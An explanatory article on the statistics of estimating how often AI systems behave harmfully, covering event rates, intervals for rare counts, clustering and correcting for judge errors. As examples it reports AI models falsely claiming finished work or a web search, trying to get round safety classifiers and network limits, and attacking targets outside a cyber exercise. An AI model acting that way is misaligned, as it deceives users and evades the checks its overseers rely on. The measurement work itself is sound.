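# Estimating and reporting how often AI systems behave harmfully: uncertainty, validation and small subgroups

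## What a risk estimate for harmful AI behaviour measures

A risk estimate for harmful AI behaviour measures how often an AI system does something harmful, or how likely it is to do so in a particular case. For example, the system might lie to the user about finished work or delete data without asking. Developers now publish such estimates when they release models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports that an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, or 0.063%.

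That figure is an event rate, the share of cases in a stated population in which the harmful behaviour occurs. The other kind of estimate is a per-case risk score, the predicted probability that a particular conversation, task or action will turn out harmful. Someone deciding whether to release a model, or whether a new version is worse than the old one, needs an event rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts rates for OpenAI's models partly so that the release decision could take them into account. Someone deciding whether to halt an agent (a model that acts through software tools) before it runs a command needs a score for that command. Knowing that 0.063% of tasks go wrong hardly helps there, because the figure is the same for every task. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra also assesses individual cases,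 but it uses severity grades instead of probabilities and pages people, who can then stop the work.

Averaging accurate risk scores over a whole population gives the event rate, but the event rate is not enough to recover the individual scores.

Suppose a developer randomly samples 200,000 assistant turns (single replies by the model) from one month of a chat assistant's traffic. A judge, which is a second model that labels outputs as harmful or not, flags 40 of them as false claims about completed work, a rate of 20 per 100,000 turns. Of the 200,000 turns, 4,000 are in one less common language. Those include 3 of the 40 flagged turns, a rate of 75 per 100,000.

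### The target quantity

Whether 20 per 100,000 is a good estimate depends on what the developer wanted to estimate. The target quantity is the exact probability the developer wanted, defined by the behaviour, the system, the unit, the population of inputs and the period. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats defining the target as part of the statistical method because neither the data nor the algorithm determines the question. It calls the usual failure "target substitution", in which an analyst replaces a hard question with a different one that is easier to compute. In this field, the easy substitution is to replace "how often is a reply harmful?" with "how often does the judge flag a reply?". Williams and colleagues make this substitution openly, stating that their rates refer to the output of fixed grading procedures that may be imperfect.

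| Part | Invented example | GPT-5.4 forecast by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | False claims about completed work | 20 categories, each with its own fixed grader prompt |
| System | One release of a chat assistant | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Unit | Assistant turn | Final assistant turn of a sampled conversation |
| Population | All of the assistant's traffic | ChatGPT users who allow use of their data; no business, API, Codex, employee or temporary chats, and no file attachments |
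| Period | One month | GPT-5.4's time in use, within a study spanning August 2025 to March 2026 |

Small changes to any of these can change the estimate a lot. The first is the behaviour being counted. The 0.063% for Astra counts flags at severity 3 or above, where 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. The same monitor flagged 13.62% of the same tasks at severity 1 or 2, where overstated confidence is typical. Someone could fairly report from this one simulation that Astra misbehaves in one task in 1,600 or in one task in seven, depending on which severities they count.

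A risk estimate depends just as much on the system, which includes more than the model. On the same 54,218 tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. Filters and other safeguards around a model also change what reaches the user. OpenAI ran the card's disallowed-content tests on the model without those safeguards, whereas Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured rates with the full safety system switched on, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

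Readers probably overlook the population of inputs more often than any other part of a risk estimate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put Astra into simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task text did not mention whether internet access was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the text ruled it out more explicitly. Neither figure is Astra's overall rate, which depends on how often real instructions resemble each version.

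A failure rate on hand-picked prompts does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 92% of more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the 8% failure rate does not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) rates such stress tests as the better tool for severe but very rare harms, and a representative sample of traffic as the better tool for estimating frequencies.

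A rate measured in March is only a forecast for April, because users change what they ask and developers change the system.

### Units and denominators

The same events give different rates depending on what the evaluator divides by. OpenAI's 2025 post on sensitive conversations gives an example, though it concerns the state of users rather than the model's behaviour. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages but among about 0.07% of users active in a given week. The user figure is higher because a person sends many messages in a week, and one message with such signs is enough to count them. For emotional reliance on the assistant, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. For suicide, they were 0.05% and 0.15%, but these also differ in definition, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure only explicit ones. Converting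 one figure into the other would require more data.

Converting a rate per turn into a rate per conversation requires knowing how the events cluster. Suppose the 200,000 turns in the invented example made up 40,000 whole conversations of five turns each. The 40 flags give a rate of 20 per 100,000 turns however they are distributed. The rate per 100,000 conversations would be 100 if each flag fell in a different conversation, but 25 if 10 conversations had four flags each.

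The more outputs a task takes, the further the rate of misconduct per task can rise above the rate per output. Anthropic reported that attempts by its model Claude Opus 5 to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, together with some rarer misconduct, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a completion is one output and an agent needs 200 of them to finish a task, a rate just under 0.01% could mean misconduct in nearly 2% of tasks, or in far fewer if the misconduct is concentrated in a few tasks.

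People outside AI companies often lack the usage data needed to calculate a rate of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares reported harm with exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur, and finds that for most types of AI harm the usage data do not exist or are not public. Without these data, a rise in incidents in the news may mean that a system has become more dangerous or that more people are using it.

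### At least one event in many uses

A small probability per use can mean near-certainty across a deployment. Let p be the probability of the harmful event in one use. The chance that a use passes without the event is 1 - p. If uses are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without it is (1 - p)^n, so the chance of at least one event is

1 - (1 - p)^n.

For p of one in a million:

| Uses (n) | Expected number of events (np) | Chance of at least one |
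|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When np is small, the last two columns nearly agree, and people often use np as a shortcut for the probability of at least one harmful output. The shortcut fails as np approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a footnote for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and gives a probability of 1. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is 0.632.

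The same formula shows that a test can find no harmful behaviour and still miss rare cases. According to Sheahan and Carroll, a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003%, or 3 per 100,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. A behaviour with a rate of one in a million would probably not appear in such a test, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to address this gap between small tests and mass deployment.

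Independence is a strong assumption here. For example, the harmful behaviour might come only from a faulty configuration that is active on one day in a thousand, when p is one in a thousand. The average p is still one in a million, and a service with a million uses a day still averages one event a day. But no events occur on 999 days out of 1,000, and about a thousand occur on the remaining day. Dependence between uses does not change the expected count. When it makes events cluster, as shared causes do, the formula overstates the chance of at least one event and badly understates the chance of very many.

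Repeating the same input also creates dependence, because some inputs are much riskier than others. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Llama's single most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. If every request had carried even a 0.1% risk per reply, nearly all of them would have done so. One person retrying one request 10,000 times therefore faces quite different odds from 10,000 people who each ask something different, and no single p describes both.

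### Fixed test items and the wider population

Many harm rates come from a set of test prompts rather than from traffic, which adds another ambiguity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates two quantities that evaluators tend to report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance over all potential questions similar to those in the test.

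The distinction carries over directly to harm. Let p_i be the probability that the model misbehaves on prompt i. With m prompts, the fixed-set harm rate is the plain average of the p_i over those m prompts. The wider harm rate is the average of p over the whole population from which the prompts came. If the evaluator runs each prompt k times and averages everything, one number estimates both quantities, but its variance differs:

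- for the fixed set, (average of p_i(1 - p_i)) / (mk);
- for the wider population, (variance of p between prompts) / m + (average of p(1 - p)) / (mk).

More runs per prompt shrink the terms containing k, but only more prompts shrink the remaining term. Suppose 10 of 500 prompts always elicit the harm and the other 490 never do. The rate for this fixed set is exactly 2%, with no sampling error, however often the evaluator repeats the test. As an estimate for the wider population of prompts, 2% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, because another 500 prompts might easily have included 6 or 15 that always elicit the harm.

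Whether a rate describes the fixed test questions or the wider population of questions can change the conclusion. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not over the wider population. A developer checking that a patch has fixed 500 known failures needs the fixed-set rate, but almost any statement about how a model "behaves" is a claim about the wider population. That population contains only prompts like those in the test. Five hundred prompts from a team of professional attackers support a claim about the model's behaviour on prompts such attackers would write, but provide little evidence about its behaviour with ordinary users.

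### Sampling error and systematic error

Sampling error comes from examining only some of the cases. In the invented example, a second random draw of 200,000 turns would typically produce between 34 and 46 flags instead of exactly 40, if flags occur independently. That is a rate of 20 per 100,000, give or take about 3. With ten times as many turns, the margin would shrink to about 1 per 100,000.

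Systematic error does not shrink as the sample grows. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000, then about 20 of the 40 flags are false, and in a sample of two million turns about 200 of 400 would be. Estimates for rare behaviours are especially vulnerable, and OpenAI warned in a 2025 post that small differences in how it measures them can significantly affect the numbers it reports. A sample that leaves out business customers also introduces systematic error, as does a simulation that fails to reproduce the real product, which Williams and colleagues identify as the cause of most of their largest forecasting errors. The usual 95% interval is a range built by a method meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It accounts only for sampling error, so with a large enough sample it can be very narrow and still miss the true value.

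### Judging per-case scores

Risk scores for single cases need different tests, because each case either turns out harmful or does not, and a single outcome cannot show that "3%" was right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. Its standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, a medical paper, gives the example of patients with a predicted risk of 30%, of whom 30% go on to have the event.

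A score can match the overall rate of harm without ranking turns usefully, or the reverse. Giving every turn in the invented example a risk of 0.0002 would match the flagged rate exactly but wouldn't help anyone choose which turns to review. Dividing a good set of scores by ten would keep the ranking but make every probability wrong. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore treats it as essential to assess both the probabilities and the ranking.

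Most of the methods come from four older fields. Medical prediction contributed tests of risk scores, and diagnostic testing contributed ways to allow for a judge's errors. Survey statistics provided methods for generalising from a sample to a population and for handling subgroups with very few respondents. Reliability engineering provided ways to put limits on the failure rates of components that had not yet failed. A language model is easier to test than a patient or a pump in that an evaluator can run it on the same input 10,000 times. However, its developer can replace it overnight, and an estimate for one version may not apply to the next.

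## Intervals for an observed rate, including a count of zero

A developer can compute a 95% interval for the rate of flagged turns, here 40 in 200,000, using several methods. Their results differ most when there are very few events. None of these methods accounts for the judge's mistakes.

### The normal approximation

Let p be the true rate, n the number of turns and k the number of flags, so that the observed rate is p̂ = k/n. Score each turn 1 if the judge flags it and 0 if not. One score has variance p(1 - p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 - p)/n. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Since nobody knows p, the usual method puts p̂ in its place and gives the interval

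p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 - p̂)/n).

The square root is the standard error, here 3.2 per 100,000, and the interval runs from 13.8 to 26.2 per 100,000. Some publications draw error bars of only one standard error, as Williams and colleagues do in their charts of misbehaviour rates. Those bars contain the true rate at best about 68% of the time.

Using p̂ in place of p makes little difference with 40 events, but the method fails with very few. If the judge had flagged nothing, both p̂ and the standard error would be zero. The interval would then contain only zero, as if the developer had proved that the behaviour never happens. With one flag, the interval would run from -0.5 to 1.5 per 100,000, although a rate can't be negative. For rare events the lower limit is close to (k - 1.96√k)/n, which is negative for one, two or three events however large the sample is.

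These failures also reduce interval coverage. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 turns, so a sample of 200,000 turns contains two events on average. About 13.5% of such samples contain no events, and the normal interval for each of those misses the true rate. Its coverage is about 86% instead of 95%.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the unknown p in the standard error. It contains every p that satisfies (p̂ - p)² ≤ z²p(1 - p)/n, where z is 1.96. Solving this quadratic for p gives the limits

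[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 - p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The centre of the interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), as if the evaluator had seen about two more events and two more harmless turns, so the interval has some width even when k is zero.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more events would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Software finds both limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

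- lower limit: the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n - k + 1), or zero if k = 0;
- upper limit: the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n - k), or one if k = n.

If the turns are independent, coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian credible interval. The evaluator starts with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior distribution for the rate and uses the data to update it to Beta(k + 1/2, n - k + 1/2). The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the updated distribution, though evaluators usually set the lower limit to zero when k = 0. Someone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the rate lies in this particular interval. For the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, the 95% refers only to how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over repeated samples.

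Many evaluators use a simple bootstrap instead. A computer draws 200,000 turns from the sample with replacement, so that some turns appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. (Resampling has a separate use in correcting a risk model for optimism.)

The table gives 95% intervals per 100,000 turns for a sample of 200,000.

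| Method | 40 events | 1 event | No events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 13.8 to 26.2 | -0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0 |
| Simple bootstrap | 14.0 to 26.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 14.7 to 27.2 | 0.09 to 2.8 | 0 to 1.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 14.3 to 27.2 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0 to 1.8 |
| Jeffreys | 14.5 to 26.9 | 0.05 to 2.3 | 0 to 1.3 |

With 40 events, the choice of method hardly matters. With one event, the upper limit from the normal approximation is only about half of Wilson's or Clopper-Pearson's. The bootstrap is no better than the normal approximation, because it only redraws turns already in the sample. If the sample has no events, every resample will have none either.

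The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals can also be unreliable at very low counts. If the true rate would produce just under 0.18 events per sample on average, the Wilson interval's coverage falls to about 84%, because a single event puts its lower limit above the true rate. That error at least overstates the risk, whereas the Jeffreys interval can understate it. If the true rate were slightly above 1.26 per 100,000, about 8% of samples would contain no events, and their Jeffreys intervals would lie entirely below the true rate. Clopper-Pearson keeps the chance of that error to 2.5% or less, which probably makes it the best choice for a claim that a harm is rare.

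The Jeffreys prior also gives a point estimate. Williams and colleagues replace k/n with the mean of the updated distribution, (k + 1/2)/(n + 1), which is called Jeffreys smoothing. In the invented example, this changes 20 per 100,000 to 20.25, and a count of zero would become 0.25 per 100,000. They smooth because they express forecasting errors as ratios, which are unusable when a rate is zero. Their statistical tests also score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome, so a forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty if any event occurred. But a smoothed zero depends heavily on the sample size. No events in 20,000 turns would become 2.5 per 100,000, ten times the figure for 200,000 turns, so a large ratio between two such rates may reflect only the difference in sample size.

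### Which intervals work in simulations

The normal approximation was the standard advice for language-model tests. When Miller (2024) wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the field mostly published scores without error bars. Miller proposed treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population, reporting the standard error next to each score, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the score to get a 95% interval. Miller considered the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

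Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current tests are too small for normal-approximation intervals, including specialised benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions, such as a set of 15 competition mathematics problems. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, these intervals ran past 0% or 100% for some models, or had zero width.

To measure interval coverage, they simulated tests in which they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 datasets. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

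| Method | Interval coverage in small samples |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Too low; 92.5% for a nominal 95% interval at 100 questions |
| Simple bootstrap (10,000 resamples) | Too low |
| Wilson | Close to nominal |
| Clopper-Pearson | Above nominal, because the intervals are too wide |
| Bayesian, with a uniform prior | Close to nominal |

A 95% interval with 92.5% actual coverage misses the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The normal and bootstrap intervals were also wider than those from other methods with the same coverage. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate.

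The simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing true rates from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly as the samples grew.

A more serious limitation for estimating harm is that the simulations hardly cover rare events. The most extreme fixed success rate they used was 95%, a failure rate of 5%, or 5,000 per 100,000. They therefore provide little evidence about a behaviour that occurs 20 times per 100,000 turns. The binomial calculations above are a better guide for rates that low.

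The two papers disagree less than the later one's title suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of examples, and Miller calculates that a new test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points reliably. Miller calls the simple bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average, and Bowyer and colleagues find it inaccurate. For rare harms, however, the reliability of the normal interval depends on the number of harmful events, so "a few hundred datapoints" is the wrong threshold. The interval still fails with 200,000 turns if only two of them are harmful.

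### Turns that are not independent

Every interval so far assumes that turns are independent. Turns from the same conversation rarely are, because a model that falsely claims to have finished a task may repeat the claim when the user asks about it.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer drew the sample and what the rate is meant to describe. If the developer picks each turn separately at random from a month's traffic and only wants the rate for that month, the formulas above still hold, even though the traffic contains many related turns. They fail if the developer samples whole conversations or wants to generalise to users outside the sample. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering by the unit the evaluator picked at random, such as a passage of text with several questions about it.

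Let s_ic be the score of turn i in cluster c and s̄ the average over all n turns. Miller gives the clustered standard error as

√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic - s̄)(s_jc - s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The sums run over every pair of different turns in the same cluster. If such turns tend to be flagged together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives back the ordinary standard error.

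Suppose again that the 200,000 turns are 40,000 whole conversations of five turns each. If the 40 flags fall in 40 different conversations, the standard error stays at 3.2 per 100,000. If 10 conversations have four flags each, the standard error doubles to 6.3, because the developer has in effect seen 10 independent incidents instead of 40. The normal interval then widens from 13.8–26.2 to about 7.6–32.4 per 100,000.

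Miller found effects of this size when testing Anthropic models on three benchmarks and computing the standard error with and without clustering. Clustering raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test gave about as much information as one with a ninth as many questions, all independent.

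A developer can also estimate the effect before collecting the data. With m turns per cluster, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m - 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if turns in the same cluster are no more alike than other turns and 1 if they are identical. When 10 of the five-turn conversations have four flags each, ρ is 0.75 and the design effect is 4, which is why the standard error doubles.

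The bootstrap can also allow for clusters by resampling whole conversations, with all their turns, instead of single turns. In the same example, this gives an interval of roughly 8 to 34 per 100,000.

Both corrections need a fair number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested resampling whole clusters on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each question from a template. Qiu kept each simulated test at 100 problems and varied the number of templates they came from. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

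| Problems | Ignoring templates | Resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 51% | 85% |

Intervals that ignored the templates stayed about 13.5 percentage points wide while the true spread of scores more than tripled. A safety test that applies each of ten jailbreak templates to ten harmful requests has a similar structure, so its error bars could be just as misleading.

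Resampling did worse still on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories covered the true score 53% of the time. With one repository it never did, because there was only one repository to draw. Qiu did better by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few templates or repositories. But when the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. Safety tests that count a prompt as a failure if any of several replies is harmful could have the same problem.

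Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered tests, with 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions each. Intervals based on the clustered standard error were too narrow when there were few clusters. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate, and estimates how much those rates vary around the overall rate, had the right coverage at every sample size. This model also had an advantage, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model.

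### More prompts or more replies

Repeated replies to one prompt form a cluster as well. In the earlier example, 10 of 500 prompts always elicit the harm and the other 490 never do. Running each prompt 20 times gives 200 harmful replies out of 10,000. Treating all 10,000 as independent gives a normal interval of 1.7% to 2.3%, which is far too narrow for a claim about similar prompts in general, because the evaluator has tested only 500 prompts. A Wilson interval for 10 prompts out of 500 runs from 1.1% to 3.6%.

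Miller's remedy is to average the replies to each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages. The evaluator can also use the same data to separate the two sources of variation. The variance among replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, measures the model's randomness. To estimate how much the prompts themselves differ, the evaluator divides this average variance by the number of replies per prompt and subtracts the result from the variance of the prompt averages.

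Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Going from one reply per question to two cuts the variance of the score by a third, and six replies cut it by five ninths. More replies can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. To reduce that remaining variance, the evaluator has to use further runs on new questions.

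A model's temperature setting controls how random its replies are. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the differences between questions. It could also hide harm altogether. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama's most probable reply was usually harmless even for requests that drew harmful replies under random sampling.

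### No events at all

If the judge flags nothing in n independent turns, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on the rate. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing no events, (1 - p)^n, falls to 5%:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ -ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n.

By the rule of three, if no event occurs in n turns, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For 200,000 turns, that is 1.5 per 100,000. The Clopper-Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 1.8 per 100,000, because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Either limit is legitimate if the evaluator states which one it is.

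The rule also gives the test size a safety claim requires. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million turns, a developer needs about three million turns without a case. One case would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Clustering raises the upper limit here too, although a sample without events cannot show how strongly events would cluster. If the 200,000 turns came from 40,000 conversations, a cautious evaluator could treat each conversation as one observation. The upper limit would then be 3/40,000, or 7.5 per 100,000, which allows for the possibility that every turn in an affected conversation is harmful.

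### The smallest rate an audit can rule out

The rule of three applies to one behaviour that the evaluator has already defined. Before a release, a developer also wants to know whether the new model misbehaves in ways nobody has thought of. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered hypotheses about the accuracy of their forecasts and one about new behaviours. The latter was that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a detectable-incidence threshold, the lowest rate at which they could expect their audit to find it.

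They assumed that the audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there would be at most 10 new types, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing one or more types at or above the threshold. Dividing the 5% equally among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is therefore the lowest rate that satisfies

P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005,

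where N is the number of sampled turns. A type that occurs 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. With N of about 700,000, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. Even if there were 10 such types, the chance that one or more of them would fall short of 10 occurrences would be at most 5%.

The rule of three gives a limit of 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring 10 occurrences instead of one, which makes the claim more believable because an automated audit could easily miss a single odd reply among 700,000.

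The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. Using this result to rule out new behaviours above 2.86 per 100,000 depends mostly on the assumption that the audit never misses a type with 10 or more occurrences. If it missed one such type in ten, the chance of overlooking a behaviour at the threshold would be about 10% instead of 0.5%. The evidence for this assumption is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues describe this as limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour. A model that hides what it is doing would be a harder test.

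## How a judge's mistakes change the reported rate

The intervals in the previous section describe how often the judge flags a turn. The judge misses some harmful turns and flags some harmless ones, so a developer has to allow for both errors to estimate how often turns are actually harmful. When harm is rare, false flags can make up much of the reported rate because there are so many harmless turns that the judge could wrongly flag.

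### From the true rate to the flagged rate and back

Let p be the true rate of harmful turns and s the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful turns it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless turns it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate f is 1 minus specificity. Flags come from a share s of the harmful turns and a share f of the harmless ones, so the expected flagged rate q is

q = sp + f(1 - p).

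Solving for p gives

p = (q - f) / (s - f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless turns at the same rate. When it is 0, the correction can't be calculated.

Suppose the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000. The flagged rate of 20 per 100,000 then corresponds to a true rate of (20 - 10)/0.9, or about 11 per 100,000. Among the 200,000 turns, we would expect about 20 of the 40 flags to be false positives, and the judge to miss about 2 of the roughly 22 harmful turns.

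| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Harmless | 20 | 199,958 | 199,978 |
| Total | 40 | 199,960 | 200,000 |

The judge is right about 99.99% of harmless turns, and half of its flags are still false.

Misses and false flags cancel out when the true rate equals f/(1 - s + f), which is about 100 per 100,000 for this judge. The flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above.

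False positives matter more as the harm gets rarer. Missing 10% of harmful cases lowers the reported rate by 10% however rare they are, but false positives inflate it by roughly f/p, where f is the false-positive rate and p is the true rate of harm, and this ratio grows without limit as p shrinks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the rules. In an invented example where the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, a labeller with 90% sensitivity overstates the rate by about 90%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and its staff treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the posts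 behind it. The company publishes the uncorrected rate until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, compared with about half in the invented example.

For common behaviours, misses can matter more than false positives. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to identify the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings, about 13% of which were remote. Judged against the employers' own entries, the model wrongly flagged about 300 postings and missed about 2,600, so its flagged rate was far too low.

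### How many harmless cases the correction needs

Developers have to estimate s and f from a hand-labelled check set, which is a set of cases labelled by both people and the judge. Suppose the check set has 3,000 harmless turns and the judge flagged none of them. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 100 per 100,000, five times the flagged rate. The check set is therefore compatible with all 40 flags being false, but also with all of them being correct, which would make the true rate 22 per 100,000. Even if f is 10 per 100,000, a check set of this size has a 74% chance of containing no false positives.

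An honest interval has to include this uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[q(1 - q)/n + (1 - p)² f(1 - f)/m₀ + p² s(1 - s)/m₁] / (s - f)².

Here n is the number of turns the judge labelled, m₀ the number of harmless check cases and m₁ the number of harmful ones. The three terms in the numerator come from sampling turns, estimating the false-positive rate and estimating the sensitivity. In the invented example, which has 3,000 harmless and 100 harmful check cases, the three terms differ greatly in size.

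| Source of uncertainty | Standard error it would cause alone, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Sampling 200,000 turns | 3.5 |
| Estimating the false-positive rate | 20.3 |
| Estimating the sensitivity | 0.4 |

The developer would need about 100,000 hand-labelled harmless turns to make the uncertainty about false positives as small as the sampling error. Having the judge label more traffic would not reduce that uncertainty.

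Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this variance, after adding one success and one failure to each check-set count so that a zero count isn't treated as certainty. They tested it by simulating a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test cases and 200 check cases. Coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 simulated true rates, whereas intervals that ignored the judge's errors had almost no coverage at most of those rates. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies, coverage for six models was 95% to 99%, though the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

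The method works less well for rare harms than in these simulations, where the lowest non-zero rate was 5%, or 5,000 per 100,000. In the invented example, if the judge flagged 90 of the 100 harmful check cases and none of the 3,000 harmless ones, the interval would run from 0 to about 60 per 100,000. The upper limit cannot be right, because a true rate of 60 would produce about 108 correct flags and the judge raised only 40 flags in total. The interval is at least wide enough to show the developer that the check set is inadequate.

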